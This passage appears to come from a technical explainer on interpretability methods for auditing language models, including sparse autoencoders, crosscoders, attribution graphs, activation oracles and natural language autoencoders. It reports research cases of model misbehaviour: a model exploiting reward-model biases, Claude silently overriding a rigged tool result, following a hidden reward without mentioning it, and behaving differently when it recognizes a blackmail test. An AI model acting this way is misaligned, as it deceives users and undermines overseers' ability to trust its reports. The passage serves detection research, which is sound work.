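Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the SAE failed. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was right not to list one. The researchers said their own result would not have been enough to change course, but other teams had also been disappointed by SAEs on related tasks. One of those teams writes in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until it found a strong simpler method to compare them with. DeepMind's team cut back its basic research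 on SAEs, although it later published Gemma Scope 2.

### What SAEs are still good for

An SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a fault, so somebody must already suspect it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it replied that it had. One of the features active just before its reply represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised that feature to twice its normal maximum, Claude's reply included the word and an acknowledgement that it could not forget. They say they might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance.

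Smith and colleagues had a similar success with their SAE, which showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which may have helped the probe. They add that simpler methods might have found the same flaw given more time.

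SAEs therefore work better for finding hypotheses than for testing them. Investigators who find an unexpected feature can use steering or new prompts to confirm or reject the suspicion it raises, but they can conclude almost nothing from the absence of a feature.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Lacking a healthy reference, Jeong compared a model with its own earlier state. Researchers can do the same with features. Developers usually have a copy of the model from before its latest round of training, so they could look for features that have appeared or grown stronger since then.

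Training a separate SAE on each version and comparing the lists would work badly, because about 70 percent of the features would look different even if the model had not changed, at the level of agreement Paulo and Belrose found in Llama. One remedy is to start training the second SAE from the first one's weights. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3, which lets researchers directly match features from before and after chat training.

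Crosscoders solve the problem by training one SAE on both versions together. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in October 2024. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and produces a single sparse code. Each feature then has two directions, one for rebuilding the old model's activation and one for the new model's. If a feature matters only in the new model, its old direction shrinks towards zero. Researchers can compare the lengths:

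share in the new model = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(old)‖ + ‖d(new)‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, a value near 1 suggests that training added it, and a value near 0 suggests that training removed it. In Anthropic's first experiments, the two models shared most features, and smaller groups belonged almost entirely to one or the other.

Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that some of the apparently new features were artefacts, by comparing Gemma-2-2B before and after chat training. A crosscoder's penalty applies to both the old and new directions, so it can erase a concept that was weak in the old model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the new model and 0.04 in the old one, and λ is 0.1. Keeping the old direction would reduce the squared error by 0.04² = 0.0016 but add 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the penalty. Training therefore sets the old direction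 to zero, and a concept that only grew stronger looks new. In a second artefact, the old model has the concept, but the crosscoder describes it there with a different combination of features.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that both artefacts were common in the standard crosscoder and much rarer in one that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. With the second version, they found features that chat training did seem to have added, including some for false information, questions about the model itself, and several reasons for refusing a request. Steering with these features changed the model's behaviour.

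A crosscoder may be unnecessary when the change is narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding an amplified version of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could see these results was much better at identifying the subject of the training than one that could only talk to the model.

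The traces were probably a sign of overfitting, since the models had trained on a large amount of very similar text. Mixing in ordinary text largely removed the traces. Commercial developers train on broad mixtures of data, so a comparison that easily exposes a fault in a research model could miss the same fault in a commercial one. A comparison also shows only that something has changed, which happens in harmless training too. Like Neural MRI, it misses any fault that both versions share.

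## Tracing a computation through all the layers

Attribution graphs trace which of a model's features influenced which others on the way to one output. This helps show how the model uses its features, which a list of them doesn't. Anthropic published the best-known version of the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to make the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

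### A readable stand-in for the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one layer but doesn't describe the calculation that produces the next layer's activations. A transcoder is a similar small network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features instead of the MLP's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Write a(k) for the strengths of the features at layer k, and D(k→m) for the directions that those features write at layer m. The predicted MLP output at layer m is then

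ŷ(m) = D(1→m)·a(1) + D(2→m)·a(2) + … + D(m→m)·a(m)

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs because their features can write to several layers, and transformers often strengthen the same concept over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This can also hide real steps. In the same example, Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

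### From the stand-in to a graph

The transcoder makes mistakes, so researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model, record how far each prediction is from the real MLP output, and add the differences back as error terms. From the same run, they take the attention patterns (how much each head copies from each token) and the factors that rescale the residual stream, and hold both fixed. Every activation then matches the original model's exactly.

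With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source, and w(s→t) measures how well the direction it writes matches the direction the target reads. The table uses invented numbers for a "say Austin" feature, which makes the model more likely to write "Austin" next:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution | Share of input |
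|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 44% |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 27% |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Error term | – | – | 0.7 | 16% |

Dallas can also act through Texas. If it supplies 60 percent of the input to the Texas feature, it has an indirect share of 0.6 × 44, or about 27 percent, and a total share of 40 percent. Ameisen and colleagues do this for paths of every length. If the matrix M holds all the direct shares, the total influence is

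M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M² covers the two-step paths, M³ the three-step paths, and so on, and I is the identity matrix.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the parts that most affect the output, typically about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

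The trace describes the corrected stand-in, which may reach the same answer as the original model through different steps. Researchers therefore treat each path as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorized a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. In one, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". In the other, Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly.

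When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, so the model evidently uses the state as an intermediate step. The evidence for the direct route is weaker, because the swap didn't test it and cross-layer transcoders make such long-range connections more prominent.

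Lindsey and colleagues also traced a fault they already knew about. They used a model trained to exploit biases in the automated scorers that grade answers during training, including a supposed bias toward chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scorers' biases contributed to this answer, but the graph showed a stronger contribution from ordinary recipe features, perhaps because training had also created a simple habit of suggesting chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A list of active features could have revealed the role of the bias features, but probably not the habit.

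### How much of the computation a graph captures

When an 18-layer research model ran with its largest transcoder and no error terms, it predicted the same next token as the original model about 50 percent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for this model and 21.7 percent for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

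These errors add up along a path. In one representative graph, features and prompt tokens accounted for 80 percent of the input to the important nodes, and error terms supplied the rest. But only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The other 39 percent began at error terms, which have no labels or inputs.

The graphs predict the effects of interventions moderately well. One feature's predicted influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The same change had similar effects in the stand-in and the original one layer later, but the effects diverged substantially over many layers. For the published examples, the researchers typically tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look more accurate than they are.

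Lindsey and colleagues say that, by their own informal impression, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained reader usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. Anthropic estimates a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single output token, so reading the graphs for a 300-token reply would take 300 to 600 hours at one to two hours each, although neighbouring graphs would have much in common.

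Tracing tends to fail on the inputs an inspector most needs to understand. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do badly on unusual text, which is common in jailbreaks.

Graphs show only active features by default, so they can also miss features whose inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact about a familiar person, the explanation may be that these features were off.

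Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an answer has a 10 percent chance of involving deception, and a graph would reveal the deception in a quarter of such cases. A graph with no sign of deception would lower the chance only to 7.7 percent (0.075 / 0.975).

### Attention, automation and other kinds of model

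Holding attention fixed leaves out the most interesting step in some computations. Lindsey and colleagues' companion paper gives the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku copied information from option B, but not why it attended to that option.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added the missing step, a way to calculate how much each pair of features contributes to the match between a query and a key. With 235 active features at each token, there are about 55,000 pairs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) calls this progress but says the results are usually still complicated because attention heads share their work.

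Researchers outside Anthropic can now make graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making them on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts the viewer and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. In one case, where a model misreported a tool's output, researchers also used a graph to confirm what another method had found in the model's activations.

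*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the work of grouping and labelling features, which Ameisen and colleagues had found no adequate way to automate. The method starts from a finished graph, so it can save reading time but can't recover anything hidden in the error terms.

Other teams have extended the graphs to models that handle images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators and uses the graphs to choose which features to change when correcting a model's default colour for an object. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, choosing features this way worked better than choosing features that were active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

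### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

An attribution graph covers every layer, but its attention patterns, error terms and feature strengths all come from running the model once on one prompt. Changing Dallas to Oakland in the prompt changes all three, so the researchers had to make a new graph.

Part of each connection does stay the same. Two features have a fixed "virtual weight", which measures how well the direction one writes to the residual stream matches the direction the other reads. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use these weights as a map of the whole stand-in. Unfortunately, millions of features share the stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together. To remove these stray connections, the researchers adjust each virtual weight V:

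adjusted weight = V × (average of a(s) × a(t)) / (average of a(t))

A pair of features that are never active together gets zero. This made the connections of individual features much easier to understand. The researchers also got a readable map by studying only two-digit addition. In Haiku, for example, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers ending in 5.

Like the local learning coefficient, the adjusted map depends on a sample of text, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the sample. It can also miss a connection through which one feature consistently prevents another from activating. The map therefore summarizes how the model processes common inputs. It also leaves out connections that pass through attention heads, and so far it is readable mainly for narrow tasks such as addition.

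### Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in a model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look because training encodes the model's mechanisms in them.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), used earlier to explain WeightWatcher, is the sum of two simpler matrices, one with 1.5 in every position and one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), the first returns (3, 3) and the second returns (0, 0), so deleting the second would not change the result. For the input (1, −1), the first returns (0, 0), so only the second matters. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to split a whole network into such pieces, each of which matters for only some inputs.

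The earliest version of the method used a lot of memory because each component was as large as the entire model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced memory use by splitting each weight matrix separately into pieces like those above. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied an improved version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

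A decomposition could reproduce every output without explaining anything if it had a separate piece for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the output stay the same whether someone removes all, some or none of the unneeded pieces. If this holds, researchers can combine the explanations of two prompts and expect the result to work for both. In principle, they could keep combining explanations until they had explained the whole model.

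The current decomposition is not good enough to trace a computation through all the layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces needed at each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. When they instead removed random amounts of the unneeded pieces, the figure was 27 percent. They also used a program to search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original's predictions, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, which means the output was drastically different. They don't know how well a sound explanation must withstand such searches.

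The method handles attention and can separate computations spread over several heads. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one piece by hand. But the largest Gemma 4 model has more than 450 times as many weights as the model they decomposed.

### Training a model to be legible

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

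One circuit determines whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Performance on the task stayed intact when the rest of the network was frozen at its average values, but dropped severely when the circuit was removed.

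Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted, before testing such inputs, that a long enough nested list would make the model close one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

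Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The team has not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doubts that such models will ever match the leading ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

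Gao and colleagues study an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on line endings, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer model. The team suggests building sparse counterparts of leading models for narrow subjects such as deception, which would need far less computing power than copying everything a model does. Inspectors would still have to show that the counterpart reaches its answers the same way as the original, as they do with a transcoder.

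## Translating internal states into sentences

Researchers can train one language model to describe another's activations in English. Anyone can read these descriptions, whereas labelling features or reading an attribution graph takes an expert hours. But nobody fully understands the model that writes the descriptions either, and they often contain made-up details.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to read. A researcher runs the original model on some text, saves activations from one layer, and asks the oracle something like "Is the sentiment positive?" The question comes with a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation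 h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The program scales v to the same length as h, so it adds activations from any layer at a comparable strength. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the program adds (6, 8).

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to a chatbot, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the saved activations, a task that requires no labels. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models that have learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training data included no activations from such models.

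An oracle can answer correctly without detecting anything about the model's thinking. It may reconstruct the input text from the activation and answer from that alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that text reconstructed from activations was enough to do well on a task used to evaluate these tools. An oracle also has its own knowledge of the world, so if the original model has a false belief about France, the oracle may report the truth instead.

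Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that better training questions and activations from several layers reduced both problems, but the oracles still made things up frequently. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 47 to 94 percent, but enough replies agreed in only 19 percent of cases.

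The questions are another weakness, because somebody has to think of them and they can suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model believes its user is Russian may guess yes.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

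Write h for the activation, z for the verbalizer's text and R(z) for the reconstruction. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers convert L into a fraction of variance explained (FVE), a measure also used for sparse autoencoders. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and L is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. Before training, they scale every activation to length one, so the text can't reflect its original length.

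An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation as input, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stop at a random point and guess what a language model would be thinking about there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

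Reinforcement learning then replaced the summaries as the source of feedback. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that gave small reconstruction errors, and trains the reconstructor on the same pairs of explanations and activations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

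The explanations also became more informative. In tests where the researchers could tell what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent.

### Good reconstructions from false sentences

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever the model represents rain, and "rain" whenever it represents Paris. The reconstructor could learn the swapped meanings and rebuild every activation perfectly, giving an FVE of 1 even though every explanation is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly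 describing what the activation does.

The warm start and the penalty keep the words close to their usual meanings. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text even as FVE increased. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) initialized an NLA by training it on implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

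To check whether their verbalizers had developed a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations before reconstruction. If the information lay in odd word choices or the order of the paragraphs, rewriting should have destroyed it. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French each reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Compressing the explanations to two or three sentences reduced FVE more, but compression also removes ordinary information.

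Hidden codes do appear in simpler settings. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on templated stories and market scenes, so every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer used some false words that its partner reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, which had never seen that verbalizer's text, hardly depended on those words. Using a second reconstructor is a useful check because a code shared by two models should fail with a third.

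An NLA can pass the rewriting tests and still make many false claims if its reconstructor depends mainly on the general subject. Dingeto also changed one specific claim at a time in the output of a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true figure is probably higher, but most details evidently had little effect on the score.

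*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result from 40 conversations. A scoring model compared the true account of an activation with accounts of other activations, and scored the true one higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it scored the true one higher only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

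An explanation can reach a high FVE by quoting the original text, which an inspector already has, without describing what the model is thinking. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA.

### Readings of Claude Opus 4.6

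The better evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers confirmed an explanation by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations referred to the user being Russian long before the reply began. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the references started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly referred to the language of the coming reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

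The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The NLA didn't prove that the data caused the fault, but it pointed the researchers to something they could check directly.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator-like tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

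The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but the attribution graph confirms only the arithmetic, not their interpretation of the model's intentions.

Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its usual second line ended in "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

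steering direction = R(edited text) − R(original text)

The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually produced "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked properly only about half the time. Some completions were strange, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers much more common. The edit didn't name an odd number, so the explanation had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the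 behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. While Opus 4.6 was writing the rabbit couplet, one explanation included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage on Korean history, got the subject right but named a specific historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

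An independent team has since measured the problem in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to split each explanation into separate claims and check them against the source text. Another test measured how much a reader could learn from the explanation alone:

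| Model read by the NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation picked out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The last column overstates the number of false claims, because a claim with no support in the text may still be correct about the model's thinking. But many claims plainly contradicted the text. One passage gave a singer's real surname as Grizzell, while the explanation offered Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. These wrong names all share letters with the real one, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

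The activation may not contain the name. Dingeto found that simple classifiers could recover the general subject from Qwen's activations about three times as accurately as specific facts. A verbalizer trained to write in specific terms would then have to guess the missing details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages increased together as FVE rose. They trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four arrows, pointing left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four arrows, so the reconstructor's best output doesn't improve, and the loss doesn't reward the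 verbalizer for a true and useful statement.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the text. If a blurred arrow could point either right or up, for instance, the reconstructor could use the word "horizontal" to infer that it points right. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported claims, for example from 78 to 61 percent on Gemma-3-12B, though most claims still lacked support.

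Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded the verbalizer for claims that another model could verify. When they did this throughout training, the explanations contained fewer errors, mainly because they became vague. Adding the reward only briefly at the end made the claims more accurate while losing less detail. Neither method can directly check a claim about what the model is thinking, because the text the model read isn't enough to show whether the claim is true.

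### Unspoken awareness of being tested

NLAs are a natural tool for detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere without mentioning its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 behaved well and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA explanations described the situation as a constructed scenario.

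Because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the readings changed too. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model grade the explanation for each token. They flagged a transcript if any of these explanations referred to a test.

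They tried three manipulations:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. More than 5 percent of transcripts were flagged in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried.
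- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The share fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLAs indicated awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding. They indicated it in under 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai.

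These percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each explanation independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, 4.9 percent of sound transcripts will be flagged (1 − 0.999^50). At 0.6 percent per explanation, 26 percent will be, the same as the rate for SWE-bench Verified. The low rate on Claude.ai suggests that false flags are much rarer than this in ordinary conversations. They may be more common on benchmark problems, which look like tests whether or not the model represents them as tests.

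Some flagged explanations mostly identify the type of text, such as one describing a task as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. This could mean that the model internally represents the task as a possible test, or only that the verbalizer recognized the problem. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent, but this confirms only the content of the explanations. The steering experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's internal state directly.

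The method can also miss a model's awareness that it may be in a test. On the blackmail test, NLAs flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly stated its suspicion. Sampling could explain some of the misses. If a model considers the possibility of a test during 20 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 28 percent chance of including any of them. But even tokens next to an open statement of suspicion often had explanations that didn't mention it, so sampling can't be the whole explanation.

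For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their figures aren't calibrated. A reading of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time. The readings are more useful for comparing two versions of a test than for deciding whether a particular model knew it was being tested.

### One layer, one token

Each explanation describes the activation at one layer and one token, so its usefulness depends on which ones researchers choose. In the couplet experiment, replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same operation reliably changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer also mattered in an auditing game, where NLAs helped an AI agent find a planted motive. An NLA at a later layer revealed the model's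 individual habits but not the motive behind them.

In experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, which made it better at detecting concepts they had injected at an early layer. They also averaged activations over many tokens so that one explanation could cover a longer passage. This helped detect invented information, such as a made-up status report, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word was most visible at a single token.

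Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented information is one of the few with a reported false positive rate. It mistakenly flagged about 1 percent of honest transcripts. But its results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare different NLAs.

They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and which method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem, even though their reconstruction score (FVE) kept rising. A developer who trains an NLA until its FVE stops rising may therefore end up with a worse diagnostic tool.

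Verbalizers take too much computation to explain every activation. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this length as roughly the practical limit. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

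Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor, for example, might be unable to describe its own trigger, and a verbalizer made from that model might have the same difficulty. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

### Descriptions without causes

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations helps developers find the causes of faults that had arisen naturally. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a function that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

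The team collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. Claude had the transcript and, in some conditions, could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. They didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings for the tools made no difference.

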